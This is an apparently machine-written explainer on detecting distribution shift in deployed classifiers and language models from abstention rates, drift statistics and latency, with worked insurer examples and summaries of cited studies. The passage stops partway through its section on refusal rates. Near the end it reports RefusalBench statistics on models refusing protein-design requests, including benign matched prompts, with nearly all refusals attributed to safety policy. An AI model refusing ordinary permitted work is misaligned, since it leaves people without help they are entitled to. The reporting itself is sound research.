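# Detecting distribution shift in deployed AI systems from abstention rates, input drift and latency

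## Distribution shift and what can be seen without labels

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to evaluate a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when a hospital replaces the scanner that produced its diagnostic model's training images, or when a bank keeps using a credit model from good years during a recession. Such models rarely crash. They keep returning well-formed answers, but more of the answers are wrong. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an experimental comparison of ways to detect shift, says that machine-learning systems "fail silently".

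The obvious way to check a deployed model is to compare its answers with the correct ones, called labels. In many uses, labels arrive weeks late, cover only some cases, or never arrive. Operators therefore watch quantities they can compute immediately: how often the model declines to answer, how far its inputs have shifted statistically, and how long the system takes to respond. How well these quantities can substitute for labels depends on what has changed and on what each one measures.

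An imaginary insurer uses a classifier to sort 2,000 incoming documents a day into categories such as invoice, repair estimate and medical report. The classifier gives each document a confidence score, a number meant to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. When the score falls below a threshold, it abstains and passes the document to a clerk. It abstains on 10% of documents, so its abstention rate is 10% and its coverage is 90%. The correct category, or label, becomes certain only when the claim closes six weeks later. By the time the labels for one day's documents arrive, the classifier has received another 84,000 documents and answered about 75,600 of them without a clerk.

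### What the calibration data establish

Before launch, the insurer tested the classifier on documents whose categories it already knew. These are the calibration data, the reference sample used to set a model's threshold and estimate its abstention rate and accuracy. The insurer's estimates apply to the stream of documents from which the sample came.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the logic for classifiers that may abstain. It focuses on the selective error, which is the error rate among answered inputs only. Suppose the insurer wants a certificate that at least 90% of answers are right, accepts a 5% risk that the certificate is mistaken, and uses a classifier with a true selective error of 5%. The paper calculates that 179 answered calibration documents give the insurer an 80% chance of getting the certificate. A larger sample gives more protection against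 an unlucky draw but none against a change in where the documents come from, because the guarantee refers to a fresh sample from one fixed distribution.

The threshold for human review is also reliable only on data like that used to calibrate the scores. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that having a person review a machine's reading is cheaper than accepting it when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the reading is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the chance that an error remains after review. If an error costs €50, a review costs €2 and clerks still get 1% wrong, the insurer should send every document with q below 0.95 to a clerk. This rule works if documents with a score of 0.96 are right 96% of the time. If a shift lowers their true accuracy to 85%, the insurer still accepts them, at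 an expected loss of €7.50 each, when the expected cost with review would have been €2.50.

After a shift, abstention can even stop lowering the error rate, while the abstention rate stays the same. Suppose the classifier would get 100 of a day's 2,000 documents wrong if it answered them all, and it abstains on 200, or 10%. On documents like the calibration data, those abstentions might catch 60 of the errors, which leaves 40 among 1,800 answers, or 2.2%. After a shift, the 200 abstentions might catch only 4 errors, and the error rate among answers is then 5.3%, slightly worse than the 5% with no abstention. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), a work on rationing computation in reasoning models, shows that in general the error rate among answers rises when the threshold filters out a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

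*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal as the shift grew, because the abstentions no longer separated hard inputs from easy ones. The experiments used synthetic shifts and cancer-detection images from a hospital system outside the training data.

### Why the labels come late

Some labels become available only after a later event. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of card fraud, which banks confirm weeks after the payment, when the chargeback goes through. Other labels exist only for cases the model accepted. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so the model's decisions limit the evidence available for evaluating it.

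*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports measured delays from a working fraud system. The bank had blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud on the card, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out that fraud is discovered fairly quickly, whereas most genuine payments are labelled genuine only after a fixed period has passed. The first labels to arrive therefore overrepresent fraud.

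*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources on monitoring, also describes labels that are lost through corrective action, as when an operator steps in and prevents the outcome that would have supplied the label. The insurer has a milder version of this problem. Its clerks promptly label 200 documents a day, but only ones that the classifier declined. These labels give no information about errors among the 1,800 that it answered.

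### Three kinds of shift

The calibration data have a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and correct answers y. This distribution factors as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). This happens, for example, when the insurer launches an app and customers begin to send photographs, but the calibration data contained only flat scans. The inputs look different, but the correct label for an invoice photographed at an angle is still "invoice".

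Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y). After a hailstorm, for example, repair estimates rise from 10% of the post to 40%, but the estimates themselves look the same as before. If the classifier gets 80% of estimates right and 98% of everything else, its overall accuracy falls from 96.2% to 90.8%, although it has become no worse at any category. Prati and de Faria warn that an alarm based on accuracy can mistake such a change for a fault in the model. Confidence scores fitted to the old mix also become inaccurate. If the other categories shrank in proportion, a smudged page that was once equally likely to be an estimate or an invoice is now six times as likely to be an estimate as an invoice, and the scores do not reflect that.

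In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, on 1 July the insurer decides that a repair estimate signed by the customer counts as an invoice, so a page that belonged in one category in June belongs in another in July. Rule changes like this are a common source of concept shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in loan policy as its example.

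Concept shift is the serious case for anyone without labels. Confidence scores and embeddings, the vectors of numbers a model uses to represent inputs internally, are both functions of the input. If p(x) stays the same, the distribution of every such function stays the same, so no refinement of these statistics can detect the shift. The classifier abstains as often as before and its input statistics do not change, even though it sends every signed estimate to the wrong place.

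Real shifts can combine several kinds of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) give an example from medical diagnosis in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. A flu season changes how common each disease is, which is label shift. But mutations and partly effective vaccines also change the symptoms that go with a disease, so neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption holds.

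All of these are changes in a population of inputs, not single odd inputs. One letter handwritten in Greek is an outlier, and if the calibration data contained such a letter once in every 10,000 documents, its arrival is not a shift. The hailstorm is a large shift, even though every individual document is ordinary. Rabanser and colleagues treat a lone input as a problem for anomaly detection, and note that tests which compare whole distributions cannot decide whether any given sample belongs. A shift monitor therefore compares a batch of recent live inputs, called a window, with the calibration data.

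### Harmful and harmless shift

Distributions shift constantly, and much of this shift does not matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas measure harm with a loss that the user picks, such as the error rate. A shift is harmful when R_T > R_S + ε, where R_S is the average loss on the source of the calibration data, R_T is the average loss on live data and ε is a tolerance. Any other shift is benign. If the insurer's error rate is 3% at launch and the tolerance is two percentage points, a shift is harmful once the error rate passes 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is a covariate shift or a label shift. They illustrate this with a benign label shift in which one class falls from 70% of inputs to 30%, but the two classes lie so far apart that a model that separated them before still does.

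The choice of loss matters a good deal in a system that abstains. Photographs from the app might push the abstention rate from 10% to 30% without changing the accuracy of the answered documents. That shift is harmless if the loss includes only errors among answers, but harmful if it also includes the work of the clerks, who now read 600 documents a day instead of 200.

Averaging also delays detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the baseline with the mean loss since monitoring began. If the insurer's error rate stood at 3% for 60 days and then jumped to 9%, that mean would not pass 5% until the 31st day at the higher rate.

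Both versions of the definition include the live loss, which nobody can compute without labels. Some methods estimate it from unlabelled inputs, but they rely on assumptions about the model that Zhang and colleagues note are difficult to validate.

### Signals available at once

On the day a document arrives, the insurer can record whether the classifier abstained, what the document looked like and how long the answer took.

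An abstention shows that the model's confidence score fell below the threshold. It is evidence about accuracy only to the extent that the scores still rank correct answers above wrong ones.

An input drift statistic measures how far the documents in a window differ from the calibration data in page length, brightness, vocabulary or embedding. It does not measure whether the model's answers are correct. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method that lets decision models built on language models abstain, deliberately leaves distance from the reference data out of its risk estimate. Under some shifts, the distant inputs were the ones the model got wrong. Under others, the distant inputs were easy, or the model answered familiar-looking questions wrongly and with high confidence.

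Response time is the interval between a document's arrival and the answer. It depends on queues and hardware as well as on the computation the document needs. Engineers have long tracked it for ordinary software, where slowness is often the failure itself, but a classifier can return wrong categories at its usual speed.

The insurer can turn any of these into an alarm by setting a threshold. Suppose it expects 200 abstentions a day and raises an alarm whenever there are more than 230, and that documents arrive independently of each other. The false-alarm rate is how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has shifted, here a little over 1% of days, or four to five times a year. Detection power is the probability that the alarm goes off on a given day after a shift of a particular size. It is about 74% if the true abstention rate rises to 12%, but only about 23% if it rises to 11%. Detection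 delay is the time from the start of the shift to the alarm, which averages between one and two days for the rise to 12% and more than four days for the rise to 11%. Lowering the threshold to 220 would increase the power against a 12% rate to about 91%, but would cause a false alarm roughly every fifteen days.

Published false-alarm figures may not be comparable, because papers define "false" differently. Here, an alarm about a harmless shift counts as a correct detection of something unimportant. Podkopaev and Ramdas count it as a false alarm, as do Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

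### Two senses of "leading"

People often describe these signals as leading indicators, which can mean either that they move before the labels arrive or that they move before accuracy falls. Suppose the insurer's post room installs a new scanner on a Monday, and the error rate doubles with the first batch. A drift alarm on Wednesday comes 40 days before the labels for Monday's documents, but two days after accuracy fell.

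Most signals lead only in the first sense, because the monitor computes them from the same documents that the model is already getting wrong. A signal can precede the loss itself only if the harm builds up slowly. If photographs make up 2% of the post in the first week and 30% in the tenth, a statistic sensitive enough to detect the 2% gives warning before the overall error rate exceeds the tolerance. Replacing a scanner overnight leaves no time for such a warning.

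Even when labels take a long time to arrive, an input signal may not reveal a decline in the meantime. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier for mental-health data as it degraded. When labels came instantly, an alarm tied to precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, went off soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off within the simulated period. The input monitor's divergence statistic, computed for each of 22 features, sometimes crossed the alarm level even before any drift, and the crossings were unrelated to the size of the drift. Significance tests on the three most influential features found no shift.

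## The abstention rate as a test for shift

Researchers use the term selective prediction for systems like the insurer's, which abstain when the confidence score is too low. If κ(x) is the score of input x and θ is the threshold, the selection function is

g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ θ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

The system answers when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0. Many classifiers use softmax response as the confidence score κ. Softmax response is the largest probability the model assigns to any answer. Other classifiers use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the answers, with its sign reversed so that a high score means high confidence.

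Coverage is the average of g over the inputs. The model and θ stay fixed after launch, so only a change in the inputs can change the true coverage. A change in the abstention rate that is too large to be due to chance is therefore evidence of a shift. A stable rate doesn't rule out a shift, because many shifts leave the rate unchanged. Refusals by language models are harder to treat this way because they depend on policy as well as confidence.

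### Counting abstentions

If the n inputs in a window are drawn independently from the distribution that produced the calibration data, the system abstains on each with the same probability a. The number of abstentions in the window then follows a binomial distribution with mean na and standard deviation √(na(1 − a)).

If the insurer abstains on 10% of documents and checks them in windows of 500, it should expect 50 abstentions per window, with a standard deviation of 6.7. An alarm at 67 or more has a false-alarm rate just under 1%. It detects a rise in the true abstention rate to 15% in about 86% of windows, but a rise to 12% in fewer than 20%. A fall in the rate is also evidence of a shift. Adding a second alarm at 34 or fewer to detect falls raises the false-alarm rate by 0.8 percentage points.

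A window of 500 is a quarter of the insurer's day. A test on the whole day's count, with a similar false-alarm rate, caught a rise to 12% about 74% of the time, so the daily test is much more powerful each time it runs. But the shorter test runs four times a day, and the average wait for an alarm is nearly the same for both, a little over 1.3 days. For a rise to 15%, the shorter window is clearly better, with an average wait of about seven hours. However, it produces roughly three times as many days with a false alarm.

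The binomial calculation assumes that abstentions are independent, but documents often arrive in bundles. A repair shop may send five blurred estimates from the same faulty printer. If documents arrive in bundles of five, and abstentions within a bundle have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The standard deviation rises from 6.7 to 9, and the alarm at 67 goes off in 3% to 4% of unshifted windows.

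The calculation also treats the 10% rate as known. In practice the insurer picks θ so that 10% of a calibration sample falls below it, and the true rate at that θ will differ somewhat. If the calibration sample also has 500 documents, its sampling error is as large as the window's. The standard deviation of the difference between the two abstention counts is then 9.5, and the average false-alarm rate rises to nearly 5%. With 5,000 calibration documents, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.2%.

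The insurer draws its calibration sample only once, so its false alarm rate can stay far from that average. When 50 of 500 documents fall below the threshold, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a binomial proportion, runs from about 7.5% to 13%. If the true rate is 13%, the monitor gives a false alarm in about 42% of weekly windows. If it is 8%, false alarms are very rare, but the monitor loses much of its power to detect shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* therefore recommends a large holdout set and thresholds based on conservative bounds such as Clopper–Pearson's.

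Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, measured how closely an abstention rate follows its target without distribution shift. In their method, a language model abstains by stopping partway through a solution. A small network uses the model's internal state after each token to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right, and generation stops once the estimate falls below a threshold. To abstain on a share α of problems, they set the threshold at the α-quantile of the estimates on held-out problems. With two models and two mathematics datasets, one of school problems and one of olympiad problems, the actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

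The held-out and test problems were random halves of the same test set, so this error is mostly sampling noise and is about the expected size. Two random samples of 500 documents with a true abstention rate of 10% differ by 1.5 points on average, and two samples of 800 differ by 1.2 points. An error of this size is harmless if the goal is only to control how much work goes to the clerks. It matters more for detecting shift, because if the insurer's true rate is 11.2% rather than 10%, the alarm at 67 goes off in about 7% of unshifted windows instead of 1%.

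### Testing ten thresholds at once

The count of abstentions uses only whether each score lies below θ. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a test that checks whether scores lie below each of ten thresholds. The model needs no retraining, and nine of the ten thresholds need not correspond to any decision the system makes.

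The test first searches for confidence thresholds with guaranteed coverage. The algorithm takes a sample of m unlabelled items from the calibration distribution, a target coverage such as 0.4, and an error probability δ. It sorts the items by confidence, takes the middle score as a candidate threshold and computes the sample coverage, which is the share of items at or above that threshold. It then computes a lower bound b on the true coverage, defined as the smallest true coverage at which the probability of a sample coverage above the observed one is at least the error probability allowed for that step. If b is at or below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. It halves the remaining range each time, so for 49,000 items it finishes after 16 steps. Each step is allowed an error probability of δ/16, so all 16 bounds hold together with probability at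 least 1 − δ.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues run this search for ten evenly spaced target coverages, starting at 0.1 and ending below 1, with δ = 0.01 and one minus entropy as the confidence score. This gives ten pairs of a threshold θⱼ and a bound bⱼ, which are all the monitor has to store.

When a window of k live inputs arrives, the monitor computes the window's coverage ĉⱼ at each threshold and averages the shortfalls:

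V = (1/10) Σⱼ max(0, bⱼ − ĉⱼ).

A threshold at which the window's coverage exceeds the bound contributes nothing. V can also be written as the average of 10k numbers, one for each combination of input and threshold. The last step is a t-test on these numbers, and the monitor raises an alarm when the test rejects the hypothesis that their mean is zero.

The experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and three ready-made image classifiers. The researchers split the 50,000 validation images at random into 49,000 for fitting the detectors and 1,000 for testing, and repeated this 15 times. They then shifted the test images by adding random noise, rotating them, zooming out, or making tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. For two further shifts, they replaced the test images with ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, which contain natural photographs that are difficult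 for such models.

The strongest competing test was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's output probabilities, which compares whole distributions, not just shares above a threshold. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random shifted window as more suspicious than a random unshifted one. Guessing would score 50%. The table also gives the share of shifted windows that a detector misses when its alarm level is set so that 95% of unshifted windows raise no alarm. The figures are averages over the shifts for ResNet50, one of the three classifiers.

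| Window size | AUROC, coverage test | AUROC, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Missed, coverage test | Missed, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 61% | 84% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 73% | 30% | 64% |
| 50 | 95% | 87% | 17% | 27% |
| 100 | 93% | 89% | 20% | 29% |
| 200 | 97% | 94% | 10% | 14% |
| 500 | 98% | 99% | 7% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The coverage test did best with windows of 20 to 200 images. At ten images, it had a better AUROC than the competing method but missed more shifted windows at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the better AUROC was of little practical use. The figures for rare errors are also rough. A split with 1,000 test images can supply only one full unshifted window of 1,000, so the bottom row is based on 15 such windows.

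The averages combine very easy shifts with difficult ones. On ImageNet-A, both tests separated shifted from unshifted windows perfectly with only ten images. A slight zoom that lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points was much harder to detect. The two tests had AUROCs of 72% and 71% at 100 images, although both reached 100% at 1,000. The coverage test had its clearest advantage on one of the adversarial shifts, which lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. Its AUROC on that shift was 88% with 50 images, against 64% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

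The speed difference was much larger. With a calibration sample of one million items, which the researchers had to simulate, the coverage test took 0.0005 seconds per window and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took 95 seconds. As they ran it, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reprocesses the full calibration sample for every window, for each of the classifier's 1,000 output probabilities. Sorting the calibration values once and storing them would remove much of the difference. Even 95 seconds is fast enough for an insurer that tests four times a day, but it is too slow for a service that tests thousands of windows an hour.

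### Why the operating threshold can miss a shift

Bar-Shalom and colleagues show the ten coverages for one window of 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, which consists of natural images unlike the source data. The bound held at the threshold for 90% coverage but was violated at lower coverages, with the largest violations around 40%. The abstention rate of a system set to abstain on 10% of its inputs would therefore have looked normal.

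This is because coverage at a threshold depends only on how much of the distribution lies above it. The threshold for 90% coverage excludes the tenth of source images with the lowest confidence, and ImageNet-O images did not fall below it more often than source images did. Many of them received middling scores where source images would have received high ones, but both kinds of score lie above this threshold, so coverage there does not change. At the threshold for 40% coverage, which only the more confident images pass, the same difference in scores causes a large shortfall in coverage.

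The insurer could see this in its own scores. Suppose 40% of documents normally score above 0.99, and a new scanner cuts that to 25% by pushing scores down into the 0.90s. If the threshold for human review is 0.6, a window of 500 documents still has about 50 abstentions, but the number scoring above 0.99 drops from an expected 200 to 125, a fall of almost seven standard deviations. The insurer already has these scores and only needs to count them at more than one threshold.

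Averaging the scores does not work as well as measuring coverage. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tried a t-test on the average softmax response. On ImageNet-O, the t-test's AUROC was 42% even with 1,000 images, no better than guessing, while the coverage test reached 100% with 100 images. In a separate experiment, their own method performed poorly when they reduced it to a single threshold.

Estimating coverage at several thresholds at once requires a wider margin of error than estimating it at one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* lists the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality beside Clopper–Pearson. By this inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample coverage from m calibration inputs is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true coverage at all thresholds at once. For δ = 0.05, the margin is 6.1 percentage points with 500 calibration inputs and 0.6 points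 with 49,000.

### Whether the t-test's p-values can be trusted

Two assumptions behind the final t-test do not hold, and both failures produce false alarms.

The bound bⱼ is a lower limit on the true coverage, which is the coverage an endless stream of unshifted inputs would have, and it makes no allowance for random variation in a short window. At true coverage c, the coverage of a window of k inputs has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/k), while the bound sits only about 3.2 × √(c(1 − c)/m) below the calibration coverage. With m = 49,000 and k = 1,000, this margin is less than half of the window's standard deviation, so at any one threshold an unshifted window falls below the bound about 32% of the time. For windows of 50 inputs, this happens about 46% of the time. V averages shortfalls and ignores surpluses, so its expected value is above zero even without a shift. Bar-Shalom and colleagues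 expect it to be zero in that case, and the single unshifted window they plot does satisfy every bound.

The t-test also treats the 10k numbers as independent, although there are only k inputs. The thresholds are nested, so an image that fails one threshold also fails every stricter one. A window with a few more hard images than usual will therefore fall short at many thresholds together. When all ten bounds fail, the t-test understates its standard error by a factor of more than two.

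Under a normal approximation that accounts for both problems, a t-test at the 5% level with these settings would raise a false alarm in at least 20% of unshifted windows of 50 inputs and nearly 10% of unshifted windows of 1,000.

This doesn't affect the AUROC comparison, which uses only the order of the detectors' outputs, but it does mean that an operator should not set the alarm level from the p-value. It is safer to draw many windows of the right size from unshifted data not used to fit the thresholds, compute V for each, and set the alarm level at the 99th percentile. *SHIFT-JEV* uses this method for its own detectors, with 200 simulated unshifted streams and a target of at most 5% false alarms. On fresh unshifted streams, the false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%.

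### Scores that respond and scores that do not

The abstention rate can only be as sensitive to shift as the score behind it. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) compares two ways to abstain in regression, where the model predicts a number and a range around it. The first abstains when the predicted range is too wide. The second uses a gate, an extra output of the network trained to signal when to abstain. The experiment set each threshold to accept 70% of ordinary inputs, then applied both to inputs from the extreme end of a variable withheld from the model.

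Across 18 datasets, abstention rose by a median of 19.3 percentage points with the gate and 4.6 points with the width rule. The rise was larger with the gate on 15 of the 18. On datasets of diamond prices, Black Friday sales and New York taxi rides, the gate abstained on 73% to 96% of the extreme inputs, while the width rule's rate changed by less than 30 points and sometimes fell. In a window of 500 inputs that normally has 150 abstentions, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would almost always catch the gate's median rise, but would catch the width rule's in fewer than half of windows. The experiment used one level of shift per dataset, so it does not establish whether the gate's advantage would grow with a larger shift.

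Some systems abstain under shift by design. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) separately calibrates each stage of models in which one stage feeds another. When a stage changes quickly, the method may abstain to signal that the stage may need retraining. Under rapid shifts in the first stage, its prediction ranges contained the right answer 80% of the time, below the 90% target but above the 69% of a comparison method, whose ranges were narrower.

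A system could go further and abstain on any unfamiliar input. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats it as a weak form of selective prediction under shift. Research on it concentrates on inputs from new classes, which the model is bound to get wrong. A photographed invoice is also unfamiliar, but the insurer's classifier may still read it correctly. An abstention rate based on unfamiliarity would therefore be good at detecting shift but poor at identifying which documents need a clerk. SHIFT-JEV found that distance from the reference data, used alone, was close to chance at ranking wrong answers above right ones, doing so 54% of the time with its smaller model and 50% with its larger one.

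SHIFT-JEV also tested confidence directly as a shift signal, using a running sum of how far the top probability departed from its usual level. The sum detected the shift in 97% to 98% of streams where new kinds of task replaced the old ones, after an average of 6 inputs for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 22 for one with 4 billion. It never detected a shift when only the frequencies of the correct answers changed. When the researchers reworded, reordered or added answer options, it detected the change in 34% of streams with the smaller model and 8% with the larger.

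### When the rate stays flat or falls

A model can be most confident where it has no training data. The simplest case is a logistic classifier, which computes z = w·x + b from the input x and gives one of two answers the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An input with z = 2 gets a probability of 0.88, and an input twice as far from the boundary between the answers gets 0.98. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier abstains on the first input and answers the second, even if the training data contained nothing like the second. The probability depends only on which side of the boundary the input lies and how far it is from the boundary, not on how far it is from the training data.

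Many deep networks behave the same way far from their training data. A network built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. An input moved along a straight line away from the training data eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the raw output for each answer changes at a constant rate. Unless two answers tie for the fastest rise, one answer's output eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its probability approaches 1.

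This argument concerns the limit of infinite distance, but pixels have a maximum brightness and documents have a finite vocabulary. It explains how a model can be highly confident on strange inputs, but only experiments can show how often this happens. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that selective classifiers became confidently wrong as shifts grew, in tests that included photographs with five levels of corruption.

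SHIFT-JEV provides more recent figures for language models that choose from a list of options. The smaller model was 73.3% accurate on familiar tasks but only 18.4% accurate at sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On those messages, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 47 percentage points. Fine-tuning on other tasks and rescaling the probabilities reduced that gap to 11 points but left accuracy at 19.2%. Even then, 30% to 60% of the model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong on this dataset and on one of financial tweets. A confidence threshold could therefore have made its answers safe only if the model had abstained on nearly all of them.

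The abstention rate depends on the level of the scores, while the value of abstaining depends on their order. Davidov and colleagues show that transforming the scores without changing their order does not change the accuracy at a given abstention rate. But when θ is fixed, a shift that raises every score by a small amount lowers the abstention rate without changing the order. The order can remain useful even after a large change in difficulty. When Davidov and colleagues trained their small network on school problems and applied it to olympiad problems, it ranked solutions almost as well as one trained on olympiad problems, though the language models solved 87% to 88% of the first set and 16% and 43% of the second. Monitoring the abstention rate cannot distinguish a change in level from a change in order, although only a change in order makes the scores worse for selecting which answers to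 withhold.

Opposite changes can also cancel out. Suppose photographs come to make up 20% of the insurer's post, and the classifier abstains on 30% of them. Meanwhile, suppliers replace poor scans with clean digital files, and abstention on everything else falls to 5%. The overall rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, the same as before. Counting abstentions separately for each group would reveal the change quickly, because 100 photographs would produce 30 abstentions instead of the 10 expected at the old rate.

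Label shift changes the abstention rate only if the classifier abstains more often on some categories than on others. The overall rate is the average of the categories' rates, weighted by how common each category is. If the insurer's classifier abstains on 16% of repair estimates and 9.3% of other documents, a hailstorm that raises estimates from 10% to 40% of all documents increases the overall rate from 10% to 12%. The alarm at 67 would miss this increase in four windows out of five.

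Pure concept shift is the limiting case because it does not change the scores. The probability of an alarm after the shift therefore equals the false-alarm rate, however many thresholds the monitor uses.

### Certified thresholds in nine shifted settings

SHIFT-JEV tested whether a threshold chosen on calibration data still keeps errors within a budget after a shift. The confidence score came from a small model that learned to predict errors from the top probability, the margin over the second option, the entropy and the number of options. SHIFT-JEV tried candidate thresholds from the strictest to the loosest, and accepted one if the upper Clopper–Pearson bound on its error rate among answered questions was below 10% at 90% confidence. This guarantee holds for data like the calibration data. SHIFT-JEV then applied the threshold to nine shifted settings. Three had new tasks, two had different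 answer frequencies, one mixed in questions that none of the ordinary options fitted, and three had edited answer options. With three training runs, this gave 27 tests per model.

With thresholds certified on familiar data alone, the error rate among answers exceeded 10% in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger. Five of the larger model's six failures came from a single training run, so an unlucky certificate, not just the shift, contributed to them. Adding data from two other shifts to the calibration set changed the counts to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. Using the plain top probability with the same enlarged set gave 15 and 5 failures. SHIFT-JEV suggests that a single cut-off on the top probability does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options.

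Much of the damage from the shift took the form of extra abstentions. The smaller model's abstention rate rose from 45% on familiar data to an average of 65% in the shifted settings, and the larger model's rose from 6% to 39%. The rate is a less reliable alarm in individual settings than these averages suggest, as the figures for one training run with the enlarged calibration set show.

The larger model's accuracy was 91% on familiar data. In the setting with questions that no ordinary option fitted, it was still 86% because the model often correctly chose "none of the above", yet the system abstained on every input. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, accuracy fell to 71%, but the system still answered two-thirds of the questions and got 16% of those wrong. An operator who judged the two shifts by their abstention rates would have worried more about the less harmful one. The smaller model's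 abstention rate even fell when the shift brought easier inputs, from about 41% on familiar data to 11% to 13% on news stories with altered topic frequencies.

Another test deleted the correct option from every question, so that any answer was wrong. The smaller model abstained on 33% of these questions. It abstained on 39% when the researchers reordered the options, 36% when they reworded them, and 47% when they added a near-duplicate of an option. The larger model abstained on 14% of the impossible questions, compared with 9% after reordering, 9% after rewording and 20% after adding a near-duplicate. With roughly 150 to 200 questions per setting and one training run, the smaller differences could be chance. Still, an abstention monitor would have had no basis for distinguishing a change that made every answer wrong from a harmless one.

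A stricter error budget of 5% caused a different problem. Certification on familiar data usually found no acceptable threshold, because 400 certification questions were too few unless the model made almost no errors. The smaller model then abstained on every shifted input and the larger on nearly 99%. These systems almost never exceeded their error budget, but an abstention rate that is already 100% cannot rise when the inputs change.

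## Refusal rates in language models

An assistant built on a language model often has no threshold θ for its operator to set. It declines requests in ordinary sentences, and the operator counts the refusals afterwards. The binomial test applies to this count as it does to the insurer's abstentions. But inferring changed inputs from a changed rate assumes that the model and its rule for declining stay fixed, and the provider of a hosted model can change both. The count also depends on what the operator treats as a refusal.

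### What one refusal rate mixes

Suppose the insurer adds an assistant that answers customers' questions about their cover. Its refusal rate could include all four of the following cases or only the first, depending on what the insurer counts as a refusal. One customer asks how to word a claim so that old damage looks new, and the assistant declines to help. Another asks whether premiums will rise next year, and the assistant says it does not know. A third writes "Am I covered for this?", and the assistant asks which policy and what happened. A fourth mentions a suicide in the family while asking about a life policy, and a filter stops the message before it reaches the model.

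The reply about premiums is the only one that cites a lack of knowledge, so replies like it should become more common when inputs are unfamiliar. Requests for more information should rise when customers leave out details, which new customers may do more often. Policy refusals should rise when more people ask for forbidden things. Filter blocks are harder to interpret. Many filters are classifiers with their own thresholds, so unfamiliar wording can raise or lower their scores even when the subject is harmless. Some filters also check the model's answer before the user sees it and can block a reply to an ordinary question.

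One kind of refusal can far outnumber the others. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models on requests for help with protein design and classified the refusals under 16 reasons. Four concern what the model knows or can do: missing ability, missing information, uncertainty and outdated knowledge. Most of the rest concern policy, such as possible misuse, the law or privacy. Of 2,223 refusals by four Anthropic models, 2,218 had safety policy as their main reason.

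A total dominated by policy refusals is a poor detector of anything else. To detect a rise in a rate from p₀ to p₁ with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor needs roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

requests. Suppose 2% of the assistant's replies are policy refusals and 0.2% are statements of not knowing. If the statements of not knowing double, the total rises from 2.2% to 2.4%, and detecting that takes about 34,000 requests. A monitor that counts them separately needs about 4,000.

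### Why policy refusals follow the subject

RefusalBench contains 47 sets of three matched prompts. The prompts in a set ask for the same work on targets with different levels of biological risk. For example, one set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human growth-factor receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a US-regulated bacterial toxin in the highest-risk version. Every model received every prompt five times.

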